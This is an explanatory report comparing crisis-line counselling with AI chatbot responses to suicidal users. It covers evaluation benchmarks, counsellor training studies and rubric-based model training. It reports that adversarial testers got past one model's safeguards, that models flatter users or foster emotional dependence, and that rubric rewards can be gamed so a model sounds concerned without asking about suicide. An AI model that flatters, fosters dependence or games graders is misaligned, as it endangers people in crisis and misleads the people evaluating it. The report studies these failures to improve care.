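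They also had testers try to provoke failures from one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, in 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each. The model had at least one serious failure in 18 conversations. It went along with the user too readily in 15 and encouraged emotional dependence in 10. This shows a persistent user can get past that model's safeguards. The labels apply to whole conversations, so they don't show when the safeguards failed. The test also doesn't show how often they would fail with a user who wasn't trying to make them fail.

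Judd and colleagues found a different kind of decline. The model in the long adversarial conversations became too accommodating, while OLMo became less inviting. A developer who corrects one fault could make the other worse, so a single reliability figure may hide the change. A cleaner test would place the same disclosure after two messages and after forty, with ordinary conversation in between. Even this test would miss risk that builds up across separate remarks, which OpenAI calls "a difficult, long-term challenge".

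### One reply under two scoring rules

Suppose the person who has lost a job has been writing to a chatbot for a few minutes, and its second reply included the 988 number. The person then writes, "They'd all be better off without me," and the chatbot answers, "It sounds as if losing your job has left you feeling like a burden, and that must hurt. Are you thinking about suicide? I'd like to hear what today has been like."

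The table shows how this answer scores on the five features that Judd and colleagues used, then on a list of criteria in the style of DistressBench. The weights are invented.

| Feature of the reply | Judd and colleagues | DistressBench style |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the risk | Yes | 15 of 15 |
| Shows empathy | Yes | 10 of 10 |
| Asks about suicide | Not scored | 12 of 12 |
| Invites the person to say more | Yes | Not scored |
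| Encourages outside support | No | Not scored separately |
| Names a crisis line | No | 0 of 18 |
| Says that AI can't replace professional care | Not scored | 0 of 5 |
| Avoids harm and moralising | Not scored | 10 of 10 |

The reply keeps the conversation open, so it does well on the feature that worried Judd and colleagues most. Under the second rule it scores 47 of 70 points (67%) and counts among the 35.3% of cases in which a model recognised a crisis but omitted a resource. The 988 number is still on the person's screen from an earlier reply, but Rein and colleagues score only the final one. If earlier replies counted, the score would be 65 of 70 (93%).

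The reply "I'm so sorry. I can't replace professional care, so please call 988 now" would satisfy both criteria that the first reply failed. But it doesn't ask about suicide or invite the person to say more, so Judd and colleagues would count it as withdrawal. It would probably also do badly on K-Bench, which rewards exploring the risk.

Rein and colleagues defend their rule by arguing that users experience the reply they actually receive. Any reply could be the last one a person reads, and a chatbot can't call back the next day. When they tried giving credit for earlier replies, the scores agreed less well with clinicians' ratings. But they had told those clinicians to grade only the final reply, so the comparison can't show which rule is better. Repeating the number also has a drawback, since some people who text crisis services resent a list of resources they haven't asked for.

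The first reply would pass both tests on the points where they conflict if it added one sentence, such as "988 is still there if you'd rather talk to a person." Adding a sentence for every criterion is riskier, because a person in crisis may not read a long reply. Muse Spark 1.2's typical reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model, and adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh. None of these tests measured whether people would read a reply that long.

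## Which crisis-line findings carry over to AI

Much of what testers look for in a chatbot's reply comes from clinical practice and crisis work. Whether a chatbot should copy a counsellor's practices depends on why those practices help. One way to decide is to identify the mechanism behind a finding, then ask whether it still works when a model answers. For example, a follow-up call may help because someone who knows what happened the night before cares enough to ring. An automatic message can arrive at the same time the next morning, but no such person sent it, so trials of follow-up calls are weak evidence that it would help.

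The test has a limit. Most crisis-line findings are correlations, so the mechanism is often a guess to begin with.

### What changes when a model answers

| | Crisis line | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Why people come | Usually distress | Mostly other tasks, with distress sometimes mentioned in passing |
| What the helper has to go on | Voice by phone, words by text | Mostly words |
| Memory | Often a new counsellor each time | May draw on earlier chats |
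| End of the conversation | Other callers are waiting | Can continue all night |
| Disagreement | Counsellors can challenge a caller | Models tend to agree |
| Emergencies | Some lines can send help | Usually can't send help |
| Mistakes | Vary between counsellors | One model can repeat the same mistake with everyone |

McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, used a language model to sort 620,699 ChatGPT conversations. Of these, 4.90% touched on mental health, and in 0.21% a real person explicitly sought help for a psychological problem. The 4.90% includes conversations that weren't about any identifiable person, so it isn't a count of disclosures. But a chatbot that waited for an explicit request for help would miss most conversations in which mental health comes up.

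People who deliberately turn to AI often do so because it isn't a person. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Of the 202, 62.4% turned to AI because they didn't want to burden or worry someone, 40.1% had nobody they trusted to talk to, and 21.3% feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, and nobody else could watch him if the participant went into hospital. For people like this, a chatbot's inability to send help may be part of its appeal.

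Crisis counsellors who work by text don't hear a voice, so the lack of one matters less for AI than it might seem, and research on text lines is a closer match than research on phone lines. Memory could be an advantage for AI, since a regular caller to a crisis line may have to start again with a stranger. But one survey participant said that ChatGPT often forgot what they had told it, which made them feel worse.

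Like AI, many crisis lines answer at three in the morning, but their conversations have to end. For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected accounts from 53 people who had used AI in a mental health crisis. One described it as a bridge until they could ring their therapist in the morning. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint article, describes a minority of users who instead drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. It also lists less obvious harms that may come first, including compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from people.

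*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on withdrawal from people. In a 28-day trial conducted with OpenAI, 981 people were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose AI for personal matters rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (participants could choose both). Among people randomly assigned to personal topics, the preference for humans fell by about ten percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for non-personal topics. Confiding in the chatbot therefore seems to matter more than just using it. However, the trial measured stated preferences, not whom people actually turned to.

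In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 16.3% of participants said AI was their only support, and 70% of this group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. The survey can't show whether AI had replaced support from other people or whether these participants had none to begin with.

A model's tendency to agree creates a different problem. A counsellor can acknowledge that a caller feels like a burden without agreeing that the caller is one, but an agreeable model may do both. About 74% of the survey participants had encountered flattery or excessive agreement, which was more strongly linked to bad outcomes than any other behaviour the survey covered. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* adds that people prefer and trust such replies, but become less willing to repair conflicts with others.

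Some specialised chatbots can bring in a person. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, studied Sona, a mental health app with clinicians on call. When a questionnaire or conversation suggested suicidal thoughts, a clinician began trying to reach the user after about 11 minutes on average. In the second phase, clinicians reached only 73 of the 172 people flagged, whereas a crisis counsellor is already talking to the person at risk.

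The clearest evidence of repeated errors comes from *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026), which ran 150 scripted conversations with each of 17 models. Each simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then refused outside help up to ten times. Gemini 3.7 Flash still recommended outside help after the tenth refusal in 99.3% of its conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it after the first refusal, although it kept asking about safety. Counsellors at one centre are unlikely to respond so uniformly. In all five model lines with two versions to compare, the newer version stopped recommending help sooner, so one update can change the response that millions of people receive.

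### Warmth and listening

On American crisis lines, ratings of empathy predicted good calls better than counts of active listening did, probably because people who feel accepted keep talking and reveal more. The best reason to expect this to carry over to AI is that people can feel heard by it. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of support after verbal harassment, participants felt more heard after reading replies from language models (average score 5.43) than after reading replies from human experts (4.15).

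Shi and colleagues found that this advantage depends on what people want. In two of their experiments, participants chose to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human, then were randomly assigned to one or the other for five minutes. AI clearly did better only among people who had chosen it. An automated judge rated its replies equally empathic whether or not people had chosen AI, so the difference seems to come from how people received them. The human listeners were other participants, so the result doesn't show that AI would do better than a trained counsellor.

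The main reason to doubt that the empathy finding carries over to AI is that nearly all models now sound warm. Empathy could predict good calls partly because some helpers were rude, but it can't separate good replies from bad ones when almost every reply has it. Another problem is that AI's empathic replies follow templates, as the title of *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) states. In the survey, 81.2% of participants had received generic or repetitive replies, which were associated with worse outcomes. Participants also rated honesty about uncertainty and limitations as more important than warmth.

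Warmth may even have a downside. In the 28-day trial, people whose chatbot expressed more empathy were less likely to choose a human for personal matters afterwards, although the chatbot may have expressed more empathy because those people were lonelier. It is therefore better to require a minimum level of warmth than to maximise it. The warning against scoring conversations by counting techniques carries over more fully, because an automated grader can easily reward a stock phrase.

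If listening before problem-solving helps, it does so because a helper can't suggest a workable step without understanding the problem. This applies even more to a model, which can produce a ten-point plan as soon as a user mentions losing their job, before they have said that their wife doesn't know.

A chatbot user may read one reply and leave, and some users want advice from the start. Among the people Ajmani and colleagues surveyed, 44% used the chatbot to vent and 19% asked it for advice. Requiring a fixed number of listening turns before giving advice would suit neither group well. Understanding the problem before advising is still worth keeping, and a model can begin by asking what kind of help the person wants.

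### Asking and scoring

Crisis lines require helpers to ask directly about suicide because many suicidal people don't bring it up and helpers guess badly. A model that receives only a few typed words has even less information to judge from. In the study by Nepal and colleagues, more than a quarter of first replies didn't ask about the user's safety, even though every user had just disclosed a wish to die or thoughts of suicide. On Sona, only 50 of 284 alerts in the second phase came from conversations. The rest came from a questionnaire that asked everyone about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm.

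The strongest objection to carrying over the rule of asking everyone is that a chatbot can't sensibly ask about suicide when someone wants a recipe. It has to judge when to ask, which brings back the guesswork that the rule was meant to remove. The rule can still carry over if the model must ask whenever a remark could mean suicide. An app that people choose for their mental health is closer to a crisis line and can ask everyone, as Sona does.

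The argument against using risk scores to decide who gets help is based on how rare suicide attempts are, so it applies equally whether a person or an AI produces the score.

However, no company can have people read hundreds of millions of users' conversations, so software must select which ones a reviewer sees. Sona limits its classifier to raising alerts, and a clinician then assesses the risk using set questions. A general chatbot could follow a similar principle by using flags only to add help, never to withhold it. A user with a low score should still get a direct question and a crisis line number when a remark calls for them.

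### After the referral

A referral leaves people to overcome on their own whatever has kept them from seeking help. The same problem applies to AI, and the evidence is at least as discouraging as it is for crisis lines. None of the 53 people in the study by Ajmani and colleagues reported contacting a helpline after talking to a chatbot, even when it kept suggesting they do so. About 60% took some other useful step, such as trying a coping skill, seeking professional care or talking to someone they knew. The sample was small, though, and only four people said they had turned to AI while actively suicidal.

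In the larger survey, people whose AI suggested professional or crisis support were no more likely to contact a professional (odds ratio 1.09, 95% interval 0.66 to 1.86). Suggesting that they contact a friend, relative or peer was associated with twice the odds of contacting a trusted person. People with supportive friends may be more likely both to receive that suggestion and to follow it, so the association doesn't prove that the suggestion works.

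Some users have reasons to refuse outside help. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed six users and ten mental health professionals. One user feared that calling 988 could bring the police, and another felt "infantilized" when told to see a doctor. Yet of 8,818 AI replies urging reluctant users to seek outside help, only 2.0% included a question about what was stopping them.

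The best argument for simple referrals is that even a low response rate produces many calls when enough people see the number. Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues (2023), in *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, advertised the American suicide hotline to people who searched for suicide-related terms. The advert appeared 16,505 times and led to 101 calls, a rate of 0.61%. If the same share of the estimated 1.35 million ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week called a line, that would be about 8,200 calls a week. This is a good reason for a model to keep giving the number, but not to do only that. It can also ask what makes calling difficult, or help the person write to someone they trust.

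### A remark in the middle of a budget

An employee using a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet due at five writes, "Column F still doesn't add up. Not that it matters, I can't see the point in being around any more." This could refer to suicide or to leaving the job.

A scripted reply might be, "I'm sorry you're feeling this way. You are not alone. If you are thinking about suicide, call or text 988 now." A purely reflective one might be, "It sounds like you're exhausted, and even getting this right feels pointless. What's been weighing on you?"

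For the third reply, the developer requires the model to ask directly about suicide and say how to reach a person whenever a remark could mean suicide. The model decides the rest. It might write, "We can come back to column F. When you say you can't see the point in being around, are you thinking about suicide, or did you mean something else? If you are, you can call or text 988 at any time, and I'd like to hear what today has been like."

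| | Scripted | Reflective | Required minimum plus judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds out what the user meant | No | Only if the user volunteers it | Yes, if the user answers honestly |
| Offers a route to a person | Yes | No | Yes |
| Invites the user to keep talking | No | Yes | Yes |
| Suits a user who meant the job | Poorly | Well | Fairly well |
| Ease of checking | Very easy | Hard | Easy for the two required steps |

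The scripted reply is the most dependable, but it treats an ambiguous remark as if its meaning were clear and gives the employee no reason to answer. The reflective reply sounds kinder but could be the riskiest, because the employee may talk about their workload for an hour without mentioning suicide. The third reply creates an awkward moment if the employee only meant the job. One user told Tang and colleagues that a gentle question about meaning would feel less impersonal than being turned away. The preference for the third reply is inferred from this evidence, not from a trial.

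The model needs more judgement for its next message. If the employee meant the job, the model can acknowledge that and fix column F without repeating the crisis-line number. If the answer is "sometimes", the model should ask whether the employee has done anything to hurt themselves today, then who could be with them tonight.

When a model asks about safety, the hardest answer to handle is "just fix the column". The model could fix it and then gently ask once more. In the study by Nepal and colleagues, after simulated users changed the subject to medieval history, between 0% and 90.7% of later replies asked about safety, depending on the model. Nepal and colleagues say it remains unclear how persistent a chatbot should be.

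### Abuse, assault and eating disorders

Contacting a relative may help a suicidal user but endanger someone whose family or partner is abusing them. One person in the study by Ajmani and colleagues had no support except the boyfriend they were having problems with. A model's memory can also endanger a user if an abuser has access to the account. The model should therefore ask whether it is safe to talk before it suggests contacting anyone or saves a note.

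Reporting duties differ too. One clinician told Tang and colleagues that she warns all her patients that she is a mandated reporter, someone who must act on certain disclosures. Reporting laws vary by place and profession, and often concern children. Someone who tells a chatbot about a child being abused may assume that it will alert the authorities. If it won't, the model should say so plainly and explain who can. It also shouldn't promise confidentiality.

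To help someone after an assault, the model needs information about their safety and medical needs, but it doesn't similarly need details of what happened. The research that found no harm in asking about suicide doesn't show that detailed questions about an assault are harmless. Evidence on referrals is also thin. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (2026) reports that 0.73% of sessions included a click on a therapeutic help button, but it studied people searching for illegal material, not victims.

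When a user has an eating disorder, the model's tendency to agree may be the greatest danger. A request for a stricter meal plan can look like an ordinary task, and a model that carries it out well may make the illness worse. The user may also feel pleased with their progress while physically at risk, so a model that waits for signs of distress could miss when they need a doctor.

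## Training judgement in helpers and in models

No list of rules could cover every request that hides an eating disorder or every remark that could signal suicidal thoughts, so volunteers and models both need judgement. Crisis lines try to build it through courses, practice and feedback, and researchers have tested the effects of a few of these courses in real conversations. Developers train models with rules, example replies, scores and written reasons, and have mostly tested the resulting models on simulated users.

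### A course that changed the calls

The strongest test of training on a crisis line is the ASIST trial, which Madelyn Gould's team published in 2013. Two staff members from each of 17 Lifeline centres took a five-day trainer course, then taught the two-day ASIST course to counsellors at their own centre. The researchers randomly assigned each centre to one of three training dates and used the centres still waiting as a comparison, so anything that affected the whole network, such as the financial crisis of 2008, would show up in both groups.

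Silent monitors rated 1,507 calls from 1,410 suicidal callers without knowing which centre they were hearing or whether the counsellor had taken the ASIST course. The odds that a caller seemed less suicidal by the end were 1.74 times as high with an ASIST-trained counsellor (95% interval 1.39 to 2.18). If half of callers would seem less suicidal after talking to an untrained counsellor, about 64% would after talking to a trained one. SPRC's *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* (2014) reports that callers of trained counsellors also seemed less depressed, less overwhelmed and more hopeful.

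Trained counsellors kept callers on the line longer. They more often explored reasons for living and mixed feelings about dying, and talked about friends or relatives who could help. But they were no more likely to ask about plans, intent, preparations or past attempts, and monitors did not find them more empathetic or more effective overall.

LivingWorks (2023), which sells the course, concludes that the course's unique features "have been proven effective", but the trial doesn't show this because it randomised the whole course, not its parts. Callers who are already calming down may be more willing to discuss reasons for living, and longer calls may help whatever the counsellor says. A caller who has just listed reasons for living will also sound more hopeful to a monitor, even if their wish to die is as strong as before.

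Gould's team suggested that the trained counsellors assessed risk no more fully than the others because the centres' ordinary training already covered it. This could explain why the two groups were alike, but not why both so often left the questions out, as SPRC reports. The monitoring took place in 2008 and 2009, after the Lifeline had made asking about suicide compulsory. These counsellors had already been required and trained to assess risk, so checking their calls would probably have achieved more than reminding them again.

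### Skilled trainers and complete manuals

Researchers also filmed 34 of the new ASIST trainers and rated how much of the manual they delivered (adherence) and how skilfully they delivered it (competence). Most trainers covered at least two-thirds of the material. But raters judged the delivery solidly capable in only 18% of the 324 recorded segments, and the trainers were weakest at running role plays.

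A follow-on study matched these ratings to 764 calls that counsellors took after the training. It found 16 statistically significant links between how trainers taught and what counsellors did, 12 of which involved the trainers' competence. Where trainers taught the segment on asking about suicide more skilfully, counsellors asked more about earlier suicidal thoughts and current plans. Where trainers ran the final role play well, counsellors more often reminded callers how they had survived before and identified people and services that could help.

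The other four links were with trainers' adherence to the manual, and two were unfavourable. Counsellors whose trainers kept closer to the manual in the final role play explored past attempts less and showed more negative behaviour, such as judging the caller, although such behaviour was rare. These counsellors also asked more about suicidal actions and about ways to manage psychological pain.

These results are weak evidence against manuals. The study measured how closely trainers followed the manual in the classroom, not how closely counsellors followed it on calls. Most trainers covered most of the material, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of skipping half of it. The researchers also tested many links, some of which would be significant by chance, and centres with skilled trainers may have had better counsellors from the start. The results do give centres a reason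 to choose trainers who can run a role play, since covering the whole manual was not enough.

Skill on a call can include both thoroughness and flexibility. *Identifying Staff Behaviors and Client Outcomes of High-Performing Staff* compared ten top-rated and ten average workers at an American hotline for homeless veterans, using three recorded calls from each. Researchers who didn't know the workers' ratings found the top group more tactful, more empathetic and more thorough in gathering information, and less forceful or rigid. The top group's clients also increased their use of health care and homeless services after calling, while the average group's clients did not. Supervisors may have based their high ratings on these qualities, but nothing in the comparison suggests that a helper must choose between covering the essentials and adapting to the caller.

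### Learning the techniques without the skill

*Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* shows how counsellors can follow a method closely without getting its intended effect. The Dutch helpline 113 Suicide Prevention trained 55 chat counsellors in motivational interviewing, which aims to draw out a person's own reasons for change. The study compared their chats before and after the training, with 756 visitors in total. On a seven-point scale, visitors' urge to kill themselves fell by about 1.5 points with the usual phase model. The change with motivational interviewing differed by 0.03 points (95% interval −0.23 to 0.30), so a large average difference is unlikely.

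The researchers also coded the motivational interviewing chats. "Change talk" in the table is the share of the visitor's statements for or against change that were in favour of it.

| Measure | Average in the chats | Benchmark from earlier research |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellor's replies that fit the method | 93% | 75% |
| Questions that were open | 61% | 30% |
| Reflections that added meaning | 90% | 30% |
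| Reflections per question | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Change talk by the visitor | 40% | 78% |

Counsellors used most of the right techniques, but visitors gave far fewer reasons for change than the method requires. A more common rating form, which scores only the counsellor, would not have shown this. The researchers attribute the shortfall to short training. The workshops lasted about seven hours, compared with 32 hours for the phase model. Counsellors received feedback on at least one chat and could attend weekly coaching, but the researchers had the impression that most went only once or twice.

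The study can't show whether more coaching would have helped. Its benchmarks come from other kinds of treatment, and someone in a suicidal crisis may have little to say in favour of living, however skilled the counsellor. The helpline also collected all the phase-model chats first, in a different season, and the analysis included only about 5% of its 14,419 visitors in the study period.

*Competency-Based Training and Assessment of Listening Skills* (Jennissen, Schumacher and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in which trainees had much more time to practise. Seventy-one new volunteers in Germany, Hungary, Italy and the Netherlands started a 120-hour course either immediately or after a wait. The course consisted of 30 hours of online theory, 40 hours of group exercises and 50 hours of supervised practice. Before the waiting group started, every volunteer took a 15-minute call from an actor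 playing Laura, a 27-year-old office clerk overwhelmed by her job and her relationship.

Raters gave trained volunteers an average of 3.99 out of 5 for listening, compared with 3.20 for those still waiting for training, a large difference of more than one standard deviation. About 45% of the volunteers had already worked as listeners elsewhere, for an average of seven years, but longer experience did not predict a higher score.

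The trial is good evidence that the whole course improved performance with Laura, who was willing to answer questions and not acutely suicidal. Nobody tested the volunteers before training. The same project developed the course and the rating scale, so the scale may have favoured people who had learned its terms. Because the comparison group had not yet been trained, Jennissen and colleagues can't say how much the supervised practice added beyond the theory teaching.

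Volunteers do not reliably learn from live conversations what their course left out. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, more than a third of experienced Crisis Text Line volunteers did not improve. Some of that is probably noise, since volunteers' results on two sets of 25 conversations correlated at only 0.45. But volunteers also get little help in learning from a bad conversation. If a texter stops replying, the volunteer is not told which message went wrong.

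The researchers trained a model to examine how volunteers changed their replies after such moments and to predict from the first 50 conversations who would improve. It was right 61.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That's far too inaccurate for deciding who should get extra supervision, and the researchers say the method isn't ready for that use.

### Practising on simulated callers

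Language models can play callers and comment on a trainee's replies, which would allow far more practice than supervisors have time for. Scoring is easiest when the work follows a script. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (2026) describes a training system for emergency call-takers that covers 57 types of incident and 100 combinations of caller traits, such as age, emotional state and command of the language. Software checks whether the trainee follows the agency's protocol, and staff compare its assessments with the recordings. A counsellor's reply is harder to score because several replies may be good.

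Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, randomly assigned 94 novices to practise with a simulated patient, with or without AI feedback. The feedback pointed out strengths and weaknesses in each reply and suggested better wording. Everyone chatted with one simulated patient before the 20-minute practice and another afterwards. The table shows how each group changed, in percentage points.

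| Share of the novice's replies with | Practice alone | Practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 |
| Strong reflections | +1.4 | +3.7 |
| Strong questions | +2.4 | +6.6 |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 | −5.5 |

Empathy was the only skill on which the two groups' changes differed significantly. The group that received feedback made significant gains in reflections and questions, but these were not significantly larger than the changes in the group that only practised.

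Empathy probably fell among novices who practised alone because the simulated patients responded in much the same way whether or not a reply was empathetic, so these novices had no reason to keep trying. The patients did react sceptically to advice, which is probably why novices in both groups learned to give bad advice less often. Nearly everyone rated the patients as authentic, which suggests that a realistic caller isn't enough to teach empathy. Novices who practised alone also became more confident in their listening skills while their empathy declined.

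Louie and colleagues trained the scoring software mainly on the same expert comments that earlier researchers had used to train the feedback model, so part of the benefit of feedback may have come from novices learning what the software scored highly. The software also made many mistakes, and nobody tested the novices again after the 75-minute session. The simulated patients never raised suicide, because the researchers deliberately avoided it.

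Feedback also turned novices away from suggestions in general. Afterwards, 14% of those who had received feedback named suggestions as something they had done well, compared with 48% of those who had practised alone. One participant defended giving advice by saying, "I do not want to leave them with nothing, and nowhere to go." Suicidal callers also value help with what to do next, so crisis-line training would have to reward good joint planning as well as listening.

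Other projects are closer to crisis work, but there is less evidence that they improve helping. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) presents a simulated child for training child-helpline volunteers. It combines a language model with explicit rules about the child's beliefs, desires and intentions, which gives trainers more control over the conversation. In *Use of a Conversational Agent for Training Mental Health Professionals*, Nobile, Elyoseph and colleagues (2026) piloted a chatbot for practising suicide safety planning to see whether such training is feasible and acceptable. *SimAI* (2026) reports that mental health professionals found its simulated patients realistic and potentially useful for training, but cautions that this doesn't show that practising with them improves real clinical conversations.

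### Four ways to shape a model's reply

A model that answers a suicidal user has also learned from instructions, examples and feedback. The table lists four things a developer can supply.

| Developer supplies | How it shapes replies | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A rule | The model reads it before each conversation, or training rewards obeying it | The model recites a hotline number whether or not it helps |
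| Example replies | Training makes the words in the examples more likely | The model copies stock phrases, or omits what the examples omit |
| A clinician-written rubric | A grader scores the model's replies, and training favours the high scorers | The model learns to please the grader |
| An explained principle | Training uses conversations and ranked replies based on the principle | The model misapplies it, and nobody can easily check |

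A written protocol can improve a model's replies without any training. In a test by Goel and colleagues, 37.7% of GPT-4o-mini's replies to Reddit posts showed at least one sign of inattention. The share fell to 1.2% when they gave the model their clinicians' protocol for answering disclosures, but rose to 55.1% when they gave it theme labels without the protocol. Instructions on how to respond evidently helped the model more than a description of the person's distress did.

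A simple rule such as "give a crisis line number whenever suicide comes up" makes no exception for someone who has just explained why they won't call. Such a rule might explain why the Gemini model kept recommending outside help after ten refusals, but nobody outside Google knows whether it does.

Training on examples adjusts the model to reduce this quantity:

loss = − Σ log p(next word | conversation so far)

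The loss sums over every word in the example replies, so it falls as the model gives those words a higher probability. If a thousand replies begin "I'm so sorry you're going through this", the model will learn that opening, including for people it doesn't suit. The examples include what the expert wrote but not the replies the expert rejected, or why. The model can also learn to leave out what the examples leave out, such as the safety question missing from OpenAI's Model Spec example.

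A rubric specifies which features of a reply matter and leaves the wording open. Writing one takes a lot of expert work. For DistressBench, a model drafted 4,613 criteria, and clinicians left only 531 of them unchanged. They reworded the rest and added 1,731. However, the model's draft followed a fixed list of headings, so the clinicians still worked within a structure the researchers had chosen. Rein and colleagues used the criteria to test models, but a developer could also use similar criteria in training.

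In a common form of this training, the model writes several replies to the same message and a grader scores each one:

reward = Σ (weight of criterion × score on criterion)

Training then makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Suppose an invented rubric gives four points for asking directly about suicide, three for naming a crisis line and up to three for warmth. The person who has lost a job has just written, "They'd all be better off without me." The model tries two replies:

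- Reply A: "I hear how much pain you're carrying, and your safety matters so much. 988 is always there for you."
- Reply B: "Losing your job has left you feeling like a burden. Are you thinking about suicide? You can call or text 988 tonight."

| Grader | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 (no question about suicide) | 9 (two points for warmth) |
| Lenient | 10 (counts "your safety matters" as asking) | 9 |

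A model trained with a careful grader learns to ask about suicide, but with a lenient grader using the same rubric, it learns to sound concerned without asking. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls the lenient grader's error "vacuous credit", because it gives marks for information or an action that the reply doesn't contain. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric rewards on medical questions, is named for the general danger that a model's scores rise while its answers get worse.

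If a rubric rewards warmth by giving points for validating feelings, the reply "Anyone in your position would see no way out" could earn all of those points while agreeing that the situation is hopeless. The rubric therefore needs a separate penalty for endorsing despair.

Scoring weights can limit how much a model gains by sounding good. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) gave up to ten points for accuracy and completeness, and at most one point for each of two general qualities of language and structure. A polished but useless answer could earn only two of the 12 points. Agreement on psychiatric reasoning among the three clinicians who provided the reference ratings ranged from 0.63 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Clinicians may agree less about how to answer someone in crisis.

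Scoring one reply at a time also can't teach a model when to ask a question and when to wait. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes a model that learned from whole simulated interviews. 32 psychiatrists played patients in interviews with both the trained model and the original, and 15 others scored the transcripts without knowing which model had produced them. The trained model did better in 76.7% of the 60 matched pairs.

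This is encouraging because the model's gains carried over from simulated patients to people and from an automated grader to psychiatrists. But the psychiatrists were acting, and an intake interview has a clearer goal than a crisis conversation. The researchers also say the model has safety limitations to overcome before anyone tests it with real patients.

### Rules and reasons in emotional conversations

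*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic's Claude models, is the best-known attempt to train judgement through explained principles. Anthropic generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, and tries to explain the rules it keeps. It uses Claude to turn the document into training data, including conversations where the principles might apply, replies that fit them and rankings of possible replies.

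One of the document's main examples is a model trained to "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics", even in unusual cases where this doesn't serve the person. Askell and colleagues fear that the model would learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. It might then act defensively in other conversations too.

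Several users of crisis lines and chatbots have likewise said that a referral felt like a dismissal. But the claim about what the model learns is a hypothesis. Askell and colleagues present it as their "present understanding", and the passage gives no experimental evidence for it. Claude Opus 5.5 tends to stop offering referrals after a user refuses once, which fits the constitution's aims, but nobody has shown that the constitution is the reason.

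Firm rules have advantages, most of which Askell and colleagues accept. They are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, don't depend on the model's good sense and are harder for a user to manipulate. If the rule is to ask about suicide whenever a remark could refer to it, a reviewer can check the transcript to see whether the model asked. If the principle is to care about the person, reviewers may disagree about whether a gentle reply that didn't ask was caring or negligent. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany welcomes the constitution's transparency and many concrete examples, but notes that many parts offer broad principles instead of clear-cut rules.

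The constitution also describes when rules make most sense, and suicidal conversations seem to meet at least two of those conditions. Mistakes can be fatal, which makes predictability more valuable. Individual judgement may also be unreliable, as it was among the helpers who never asked about suicide and is among models that miss indirect signs. This reasoning supports a small required minimum for these conversations, with judgement covering the rest. The constitution's argument against following rules applies when doing so doesn't help the person, so it doesn't justify withholding a crisis line number from someone in danger.

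Experience since January 2026 also suggests that written principles don't remove the need for specific instructions. When Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 gave worse replies about suicide, Anthropic's main remedy was a new system prompt. Anthropic has not said that the constitution caused the decline, but training that included the constitution did not prevent it.

A developer can also give a model the reason for a rule, as in "If a remark could mean suicide, ask directly, because many suicidal people don't say so unless somebody asks." A reviewer can check whether the model follows the instruction, and the reason may help the model recognise that it needn't ask again when the user has just answered. *As 988 transformed crisis care, counselors balanced new rules with professional judgment* (Schoenherr, 2026) describes a study in which transparent management helped keep counsellors' morale strong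 as their centres introduced new performance measures. The parallel is loose, because morale is not the same as skill and a model may not benefit from reasons as people do. To test this directly, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same rule, including the reason for only one of them, and compare how they answer remarks the rule's author didn't anticipate.

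## Auditing judgement in calls and in model conversations

A supervisor can tell from a recording whether a counsellor asked about suicide. A choice that no rule dictated is harder to check. If a counsellor suggests that the caller spend the evening with their brother, then drops the idea and goes back to listening, two experienced supervisors may disagree about whether that was wise. Crisis lines handle this by noting what the counsellor did on a call and separately rating how well they did it.

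### RAND's form, item by item

The form that RAND's monitors used on the Californian calls has eight sections. Jaycox, Ramchand and colleagues published it in *RAND’s Silent Monitoring Protocol for Assessing Suicide Crisis Line Call Content*.

| Section | What the monitor records | Type of item |
|---|---|---|
| A. Call characteristics | Caller put on hold, bad line, repeat caller | Mostly yes or no |
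| B. Content | Problems raised, such as work or grief | Tick if raised |
| C. Suicide risk | Current and past thoughts, past attempts, any action taken just before or during the call | Mostly yes, no, don't know or not discussed |
| D. Imminent risk | Whether the danger was immediate, and whether the centre sent help | Yes, no or don't know |
| E. Action plan, for imminent risk only | Plans for coping, safety, company and professional help | Mostly yes or no |
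| F. Counsellor's behaviour | Twelve behaviours, from reflecting feelings to preaching | 0 to 3 |
| G. Distress | The caller's distress at the start and end | 0 to 3 |
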